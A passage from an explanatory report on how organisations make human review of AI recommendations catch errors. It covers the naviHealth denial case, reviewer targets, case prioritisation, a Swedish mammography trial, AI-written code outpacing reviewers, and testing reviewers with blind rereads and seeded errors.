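Even if this account is accurate, the target could still have shortened stays. A doctor signs every denial, but a coordinator can extend a stay without involving a doctor. A length-of-stay target puts pressure on coordinators. In the model, it adds a penalty for approving extra days but none for passing the case to a doctor who may refuse them.

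Former coordinators described having less power than the company says. They told STAT that they had to request extensions and that doctors refused most of these requests. If only one request in four succeeds, trying to correct an error worth 10 has an expected value of 2.5, and the threshold is 80% before any penalty.

The doctors might still have caught mistakes if they reviewed each case independently. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations for more care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company did not know about these complaints and that it trains doctors to read the whole file.

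At least one doctor did cite the prediction. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict predicted that 85-year-old Frances Walter would recover from a shattered shoulder in 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure when concluding that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A judge later ordered the insurer to pay for more than three additional weeks of care.

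#### What the denial figures can show

Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of first denials for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The rise overlaps with naviHealth's work for the insurer, which began in July 2019, but it came before naviHealth adopted the 1% margin. The denial rate also covers requests to enter a facility, while the 1% target, which people often cite alongside it, measured how long patients stayed.

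Other practices could explain it better. From 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they sent a doctor a request for admission. UnitedHealth Group says the doctors never relied on these reports to deny care. Ross and Herman also found internal rules that stopped frontline staff from approving certain requests, including most from nursing home residents. Staff had to send these to doctors, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed this and said it had sent complex cases to doctors for their expertise. It dropped the restrictions in November 2023.

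#### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their widely quoted claim that the AI tool nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on successful appeals, which can't show how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

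In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise.

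On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) ruled on which documents UnitedHealth had to give the families. The families had asked for material on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth had agreed to provide the criteria it used to judge medical directors but objected to doing the same for coordinators. It argued that coordinators can't deny care, so their targets couldn't show that doctors relied on the software.

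Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected that argument and found the coordinators' documents directly relevant. She ordered UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents going back to November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay, but refused the families' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. UnitedHealth also had to provide documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, what its internal AI Review Board found and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

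These documents may not show how often naviHealth punished people for missing the target. A UnitedHealth manager stated under oath that personnel files generally don't record why the company dismissed someone, beyond a code such as "involuntary", and don't include managers' notes. An organisation would need better records to know whether it penalises disagreement.

UnitedHealth needed more time to collect the material. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports the first extension. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) later moved the deadline for the disciplinary documents to 20 May.

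In the latest dispute, the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because it didn't include the review they had been promised, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), the court allowed this on 1 September without deciding whether the defence would succeed.

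No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the court told both sides to propose new deadlines.

### Quieter ways to discourage disagreement

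An organisation can discourage overrides without setting an agreement target or threatening anyone. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend officials' next step in a case. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International reported, based on documents it obtained from the department, that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. The Home Office says that officials review every recommendation.

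A written explanation adds to the time an override takes. If it adds 3 units in the model, the threshold rises from 20% to 50% even without a penalty. Explanations still help supervisors spot mistaken overrides and help developers fix the system. Requiring one for acceptances too would bring the threshold back to 20%, but at 30 seconds each, explanations for 1,200 cases would take ten hours a day, the work of about two more reviewers at 85% utilisation. It would take less time to let reviewers choose a reason from a short list when they disagree and ask for a full explanation only in a sample of cases.

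From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile, but they questioned fewer than one in 100, according to a 2019 article by Jędrzej Niklas for the research group AlgorithmWatch. He attributes this to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

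Each of those reasons corresponds to a term in the model. A lack of time makes an override more burdensome, fear of supervisors adds an expected penalty, and trust in the software lowers how likely the clerk thinks it is to be wrong. The override rate alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered most, but if the software made mistakes in more than 1% of cases, the clerks must have left some uncorrected.

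### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

People don't always give in to this kind of pressure. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a software risk score, based on public records, to help decide whether to investigate reports of suspected abuse or neglect. After the county introduced the tool, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some scores. This accident tested the staff under real working conditions.

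The researchers compared the scores staff saw with the scores the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They did change their decisions in response to the tool, so they weren't ignoring it.

Under the model, an approval step might not have stopped them, because leaving a child in danger is a much more serious mistake than most errors in a claims queue. If correcting an error is worth 50 instead of 10, extra time of 2 and a penalty of 5 give a threshold of only 14%. Information from the call also helped the screeners judge when a score looked wrong.

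The study covers only one agency, and some of the wrong scores still influenced decisions. The correct score is also only an estimate of risk, so resisting a wrong one doesn't prove that the screeners made the right decision for the child. But the study is good evidence that requiring approval doesn't by itself make people accept scores without question, especially if they have their own information and a strong reason to use it.

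### Sanctions that don't punish every override

An organisation may need sanctions for reviewers who work carelessly, but their effect depends on what triggers them. Here the value of correcting an error is again 10, the extra time is 2 and the expected penalty is 5:

| What triggers the penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Any override | 70% |
| A wrong override | 47% |
| A wrong override or a missed error | 35% |

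If the organisation penalises only wrong overrides, a reviewer who is fairly sure that a recommendation is wrong has less to fear from overriding it, because the penalty probably won't apply. Penalising missed errors as well gives the reviewer a reason not to accept everything. Doing this fairly requires rereading acceptances as often as overrides. In many organisations supervisors look only at overrides, so a reviewer who wrongly accepts a recommendation runs almost no risk.

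Even this arrangement punishes honest mistakes in difficult cases. It may be better to reserve sanctions for reviewers who didn't do the required checks and to respond to wrong judgements with training.

### Choosing a target

Volume targets are the easiest to measure and to game. Reviewers can choose the quick cases, pass difficult ones to a colleague or accept recommendations without reading the file. In the staffing example, a case that needs only a code comparison takes 3 minutes and one that needs the full medical record takes 23, so a reviewer credited per case would earn almost eight times as much credit per hour by taking only the first kind. Giving credit in proportion to the time each type of case normally takes removes this incentive, as does assigning cases at random, but neither stops reviewers from accepting recommendations without reading the file.

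Agreement targets are harder to justify. A reviewer can reach 100% by accepting everything, while a perfect reviewer will miss any target that is stricter than the AI's accuracy. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. More generally:

**Highest possible catch rate = (1 − agreement target) ÷ AI error rate**

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers with a 97% agreement target can catch at most 60% of the errors, and those with a 99% target can catch at most 20%. They reach these limits only if every override corrects an error. When the target applies to an average, as at naviHealth, reviewers can also meet it by balancing errors in one direction against errors in the other. Requiring a minimum number of overrides doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers can meet the quota by making trivial changes or rejecting sound recommendations.

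Agreement figures are still worth collecting. If one reviewer overrides the AI three times as often as colleagues with similar cases, or never overrides it at all, a manager should reread some of that reviewer's decisions. UnitedHealth describes its own target roughly this way, as a prompt for supervisors to look at why a reviewer missed it. Whether it works that way depends on whether reviewers who had good reasons are still penalized.

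A quality target, such as a required catch rate on seeded errors combined with a limit on wrong overrides, comes closest to what the organisation wants. Without that limit, reviewers can score well by rejecting anything slightly suspicious. They may also learn to recognise the seeded errors and take care only with those. If the organisation measures quality by the number of appeals, staff can lower that number by discouraging people from appealing. Former naviHealth coordinators felt uncomfortable when supervisors wanted them to ask patients why they had appealed, although the company said it was trying to find unresolved problems.

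Quality figures for individuals are also unreliable. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. That is far too imprecise to justify a bonus or a dismissal. A team of 24 reviewers, each tested on 20 errors, would have 480 results and a margin of about four points.

Having no target suits small teams that handle a few serious cases. It removes the incentive to rush, but reviewers may slow down, let difficult cases sit or spend their time on the ones that interest them. Informal pressure can also replace the target if a supervisor asks about speed every week and never about errors. An organisation without targets still needs to track review times, the backlog and the catch rate.

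For most large queues, the least risky approach is probably to base a volume expectation on the timing study, weight it by type of case, and set a quality target for the whole team. If the team can't meet both, the manager should first check whether it has enough reviewers.

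## Deciding which cases people review and in what order

A team that can't meet both its volume and quality targets may have too few reviewers, or it may be reviewing cases that don't need a person. Whether a person improves a decision depends on how good the AI and the reviewer are, and on what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't.

### Whether a person makes the decision better

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but the result depended on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short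 of the AI alone by 0.54.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written medical cases | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The experiments in the first two rows used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The third row comes from a randomised trial described by Sánchez, in which doctors worked with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the table.

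Those experiments mostly predate current systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI, and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation.

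AI is now more accurate than people at some difficult work. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which starts from a patient's complaint and then chooses questions and tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 hard cases, while general physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

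Suppose a doctor checks the AI's answers to 100 of the hard cases, and the two make mistakes independently. Given this gap, the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in roughly 6 cases, while the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in roughly 53. Even if the doctor corrected the AI in all 6 cases, the review would introduce more errors than it fixed if the doctor also overrode the AI in more than 6 of the 53, or about one in nine.

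The published comparison is between doctors and the AI working separately on simulated cases. A doctor reviewing the AI's answer might do better than these doctors did, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. But it is no longer safe to assume that a qualified person will improve the AI's answer.

Some evidence supports leaving the reviewer out of certain narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its output. Among 900 people, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

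#### What a person can add besides accuracy

A reviewer may know something missing from the AI's input. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had heard the call, and a care coordinator may know that a patient lives alone up two flights of stairs. This is a reason to send a case to someone who has that information or can get it, rather than to someone who sees only the file the software used.

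Review can also make a named person accountable, meaning that they must be able to explain the decision and answer for it. They need enough time to understand the case, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't explain any of them. They also need the authority to change the outcome.

People may also want a hearing, where they can give their side and get a response, even if the decision stays the same. A reviewer who approves recommendations without speaking to the people affected doesn't give them a hearing, but an appeal to a person might. An organisation that wants review for this reason could automate the first decision and put its staff time into appeals, if waiting for an appeal does little harm and people can easily request one.

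### Where a minute of review does the most good

Once an organisation knows which cases could benefit from a person, it can rank them by how much harm each minute of review prevents:

**Priority = error rate × harm per uncaught error × expected gain in catch rate ÷ review minutes**

The gain in catch rate is the catch rate of a careful review minus that of whatever review the case would get otherwise. If nobody would look at the case, the gain is the careful review's full catch rate.

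Suppose an insurer's AI proposes two kinds of denial. One is based on a mismatch between two codes, and the other would end a patient's stay in rehabilitation.

| | Code mismatch | Rehabilitation stay |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 8% | 4% |
| Harm per uncaught error | $100 | $6,000 |
| Gain in catch rate | 50 points | 40 points |
| Harm prevented per case | $4 | $96 |
| Review minutes | 3 | 23 |
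| Harm prevented per minute | $1.33 | $4.17 |

The rehabilitation cases should come first, although the AI makes fewer errors on them than on code mismatches and each takes nearly eight times as long to review. Ten reviewers with six hours each have 3,600 minutes, so they can't review everything if the day brings 840 code mismatches and 120 rehabilitation cases. Starting with the rehabilitation cases prevents about $12,600 of harm, compared with about $7,800 if reviewers start with the code mismatches because they are quicker or because the AI gets more of them wrong.

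The rule leaves out wrong overrides, which can matter more than any other factor when little money is at stake in a case. If reviewers wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations and each mistake costs $200, reviewing a code mismatch prevents $4 of harm on average and causes $1.84. If the AI's error rate on these cases fell to 1%, a review would prevent 50 cents of harm and cause $1.98. The insurer should then stop reviewing them, even if its reviewers have time to spare.

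A low-priority case isn't always safe. If the AI often makes serious mistakes that reviewers can't detect, the gain in catch rate is close to zero, so the rule puts the case at the bottom of the list. The remedy is to find better evidence or stop using the AI for that decision.

#### When the system is confidently wrong

The rule fails badly if the error rate comes from the AI's own confidence score. Suppose doctors start prescribing a new treatment that was missing from the AI's training data, and the AI wrongly denies 40% of the claims for it, but its confidence scores imply an error rate of 1%. The harm, catch rate and review time are the same as for rehabilitation.

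With the 1% figure, these claims have a priority of $1.04 per minute and go to the bottom of the list. With the true figure, their priority is about $42 per minute, ten times that of the rehabilitation cases. If 60 such claims arrive each day, the insurer does $144,000 of harm a day. The insurer is also unlikely to notice the mistake, because people record errors only in the cases they review.

An organisation can protect itself by estimating error rates from past cases that people have carefully reread, and by sending a random sample of every case type to a reviewer regardless of the AI's confidence. Each day, a 5% sample would include three of these claims and take 69 minutes to review. Even if reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one within five working days. If they find even one, the insurer should have people read more claims of that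 type.

#### The order of the queue

Ranking by harm prevented per minute is also a sensible way to order the day's reviews, except that cases with close deadlines should go first. A denial that sends a patient home tomorrow needs review today, while a small bill can wait a week. Low-ranked cases selected for review need a maximum waiting time, or newer cases will keep pushing them back.

Changing the order of cases to offset fatigue seems to gain little when batches are short and readers are trained. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in English breast screening. Two people read each batch of scans, and for half the batches the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that the two readers would tire on different women's scans. Among nearly 1.2 million women, readers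 found cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that an organisation can reduce human review without worse results comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, software scored half the women's scans for cancer risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

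The routing accounts for almost all of the 44% cut in readings. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the software scores each scan from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score, and only a 10 counts as elevated risk. If scans that score 10 get two readings and the rest get one, the average is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% reduction.

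In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed 105,934 women to see what the radiologists had missed. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the published rates.

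| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The margin of error ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the method narrowly passed.

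The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, while some might never have made the woman ill, which is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

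#### Why it worked there

Swedish screening normally used two readings per scan, so the trial could drop second readings and still have at least one radiologist read every woman's scan. It therefore provides little evidence about an insurer that goes from one reviewer to none. The time savings came from dropping second readings, and nobody gave the remaining radiologist a shorter time limit.

The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, which may have mattered, since inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch's team. The software's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The researchers could also check their results because missed cancers usually come to light, whereas an insurer that wrongly denies a claim may never learn of the error.

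The trial tested the routing and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the results. According to ecancer, it also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. A hospital with different equipment would need to check its own results before copying the routing.

### Changing how reviewers see the advice

An organisation can change when and how the recommendation appears in the cases that people still review. Most of these changes take reviewers' time. The table uses the earlier insurer, with 1,200 cases a day and 120 hours of review. The times given for each change are assumptions.

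| Design | Assumption | Change in review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | 1 extra minute per case | 20 hours more |
| Forced pause | 30 seconds per case | 10 hours more |
| Explanation | 15 seconds to read | 5 hours more |
| Warning | 2 seconds to read | 40 minutes more |
| Batch approval | Reviewers open one case in ten | 108 hours less |

At 85% utilisation, twenty hours is the work of about four reviewers.

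**Judging first**, where reviewers record their own findings before seeing the AI's, is meant to keep them from anchoring on its answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first seems to make people more attached to their own answers, which helps only when those answers are good.

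In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, which used an accurate system, people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice improved only about half as much as they would have by accepting every AI answer. Judging first therefore suits cases where reviewers are at least as accurate as the AI or have information it lacks. It also provides a measure of how accurate reviewers are without help.

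**Forced pauses** keep people from accepting advice the moment it appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions about food and nutrition with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to answer first, and some saw it only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the advice with an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

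A pause gives a reviewer time but no new evidence, and making people respond more slowly was among the remedies that failed to improve the detection of rare targets. Pauses make more sense when used selectively. Adding 30 seconds to each of the 120 cases that need the full medical record takes only an hour a day.

Explanations have a mixed record. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference was not statistically significant,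 so the explanations did not reliably reveal even a serious fault.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. In the 2026 update, people improved more with AI when it gave explanations, but that improvement is measured against people working alone and doesn't show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

**Warnings** take the least time but also seem to be the least effective. In Skitka's flight task, a short briefing reduced commission errors, but an instruction to verify did not. Training has limits too. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled doctors trained to use AI. A warning should be easier to take seriously if it appears only on doubtful cases, but like the routing rule, it won't be triggered when the system is wrong but reports high confidence.

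**Batch approval** saves the most time, but its safety depends on how many cases someone opens. The English screening trial doesn't show how many are enough, because its readers looked at every scan in the batch. Sampling theory gives a rough guide. If a reviewer opens 30 random cases from a large batch and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 10%, because a batch with that many errors would produce a clean sample about 4% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 clean cases, and more if the reviewer sometimes misses errors.

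Batch approval can work for large numbers of similar cases where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. The organisation should record it as approval by sample, so that nobody later thinks someone reviewed each case individually.

### When AI writes code faster than people can read it

Software companies have faced a large-scale shortage of reviewers. Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes, but reviewers have no more time to read them.

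*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. Ten months later, they had nearly reached that target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

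IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports that the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The extra changes were larger, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

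When output is growing, a falling human review rate understates the increase in changes that no person reviews. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200 while its human review rate falls from 89% to 68%, its reviewers handle 136 changes a month instead of 89, but the number that no person reviews still rises from 11 to 64.

The same decline appears outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines in public code for AI research. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes written without AI, so reviewers appear to be paying less attention to both. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, but that explanation is less natural for the changes written without AI.

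#### What happened to defects

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and so did fixes after release. This is evidence that less human review need not lead to more faulty changes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may not have been catching much.

The lost reviews may still have been useful. The same rate of reversals on twice as many changes means twice as many reversals. Security holes and poor design can also take longer than a few months to show up, and the most recent drop in human review affected the changes that had the least time for problems to appear. Colleagues also learn the code by reviewing it, which a count of reversals can't measure.

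#### Four ways to respond

Hiring more reviewers keeps the old standard but is hard to do quickly, because a good reviewer has to know the code, and most reviewers are also the developers who write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the typical respondent already spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Doubling that would take 12 to 20 hours of a 40-hour week.

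Limiting how many unreviewed changes each code author can have open may reduce releases only slightly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, a gap it attributes to human bottlenecks. If much of the extra code is waiting for people anyway, a limit would have little effect on what gets released. Authors can also do more of the checking themselves. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this among the most useful strategies, and the researchers recommend requiring authors to run an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague to review the code.

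A company can also narrow what people look at. In the same survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Under the same routing rule, a change to how customers log in deserves a person's time before a change to the colour of a button. However, the survey recorded developers' opinions of what helps and did not count defects.

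Automated review is the only one of the four that can grow as fast as the code. But developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because someone still has to deal with the AI's comments. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. Rules on human review vary widely. Newman and colleagues note that the software company StrongDM forbids human review of its agents' code, while guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, require it for every change.

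A company that is unsure whether its low-risk changes need human review could randomly assign them to human or automated review and count the defects in each group over the following months. To tell a defect rate of 2% from one of 3%, it would need about 3,800 changes in each group. The company that He and colleagues studied produced about 7,000 changes a month, so it could have assembled both groups in five weeks.

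## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Whichever cases an organisation sends to reviewers, it still has to find out how many wrong recommendations they correct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have been trained and can stop the system. Or someone can watch reviewers work with the AI and measure whether they notice its errors. A checklist is easier to complete, but a review process can pass it without catching any errors. Testing takes time and expertise, and a result from one queue may not apply to another.

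### Two queues with the same override rate

The override rate costs almost nothing to collect, but it can't show whether a review works. Suppose two teams each handle 10,000 cases:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 800 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 280 | 320 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly overridden | 96 (1%) | 55 (0.6%) |
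| **Total overrides** | **376** | **375** |
| **Uncaught errors** | **120** | **480** |

Both teams override about 3.8% of recommendations, but Team B misses four times as many errors. The rate combines three unknown figures:

**Override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × wrong override rate**

Many combinations of the three factors give the same override rate. For example, Team A's rate could stay flat if its AI got worse while its reviewers became less careful.

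Rereading the overrides doesn't reveal the 480 errors that Team B missed, because they are all among the cases it accepted. A manager who audited only overrides would conclude that Team B was doing better, since 85% of its overrides correct a real error, compared with 74% in Team A.

### What the logs can show

Review time is the next easiest measure to collect, but very short reviews can go unnoticed in an average. If reviewers approve 30% of cases in ten seconds each and spend 8.5 minutes on each of the others, their average is six minutes, the same as in the earlier timing study.

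The share of reviews that are implausibly short is a more useful measure. The timing study can supply a minimum review time for each type of case. If careful reviewers finish only 5% of rehabilitation cases in under eight minutes, but the live team finishes 30% that fast, someone should reread the cases the live team finished that fast.

A short review can still be a good one. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of words. Those who received an AI recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds, while those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. A long review time isn't proof of a careful review either, since a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch.

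Logs can also record which documents a reviewer opened, and these records put a rough ceiling on the catch rate. If an error is visible only in the medical record, and reviewers open the record in 40% of the cases with such errors, they can't catch many more than 40% of those errors except by luck.

Reviewers may catch far fewer errors than the ceiling allows, because people can open a document and still ignore it, as many students did in the prescribing experiment. AI reviewers may behave differently. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The model corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed the mistake, and missed it only when it had not looked up such a line. The test did not study human reviewers, and with only 20 cases, the true correction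 rate after such a lookup could be as low as 83%.

A record of steps can also make a review look worse than it is. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug round with planted errors and hazards. They typically performed only one of the seven steps in the required double-check, yet they spotted or avoided six of the eight problems.

### Blind second review

To find the errors that reviewers accepted, someone has to reread accepted cases. In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision.

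With 500 random cases from each team, this would find on average 6 uncaught errors for Team A and 24 for Team B:

| | Uncaught errors in the sample | Estimate per 10,000 cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 6 of 500 | 120 | 55 to 260 |
| Team B | 24 of 500 | 480 | 320 to 700 |

The intervals don't overlap, so rereading 500 cases per team is enough to tell the two teams apart, which wasn't possible from the override rate. This takes about 50 hours per team at six minutes a case. The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of the catch rate, because only about 20 of Team A's 500 cases contain a wrong recommendation. If reviewers caught 14 of those 20, the interval for the catch rate would run from 48% to 85%.

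The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of sound decisions, Team A's sample will contain about ten false disagreements alongside the six real errors. A third person therefore needs to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which reviewer made which decision.

Errors are harder to catch when people and AI go wrong on the same cases. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied ten sets of decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. They simulated a process in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, without having seen its answer. Some cases evidently mislead both people and AI. A blind second review will miss many of these errors, so it tends to underestimate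 how often the AI is wrong.

A second reviewer can also mistake a correct AI answer for an error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts who rated the video unaided accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it. When the second reviewer and the AI disagree, whoever decides between them should therefore see the AI's evidence before ruling.

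### Testing with seeded errors

An organisation that seeds errors into the AI's recommendations knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the case, so it doesn't have to work out afterwards whether the reviewer or the AI was right. Seeding also supplies enough wrong recommendations to measure the catch rate directly.

Airports have used this method for years. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where the software was meant to add an item to 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored better on the added images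 were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores measured a relevant skill.

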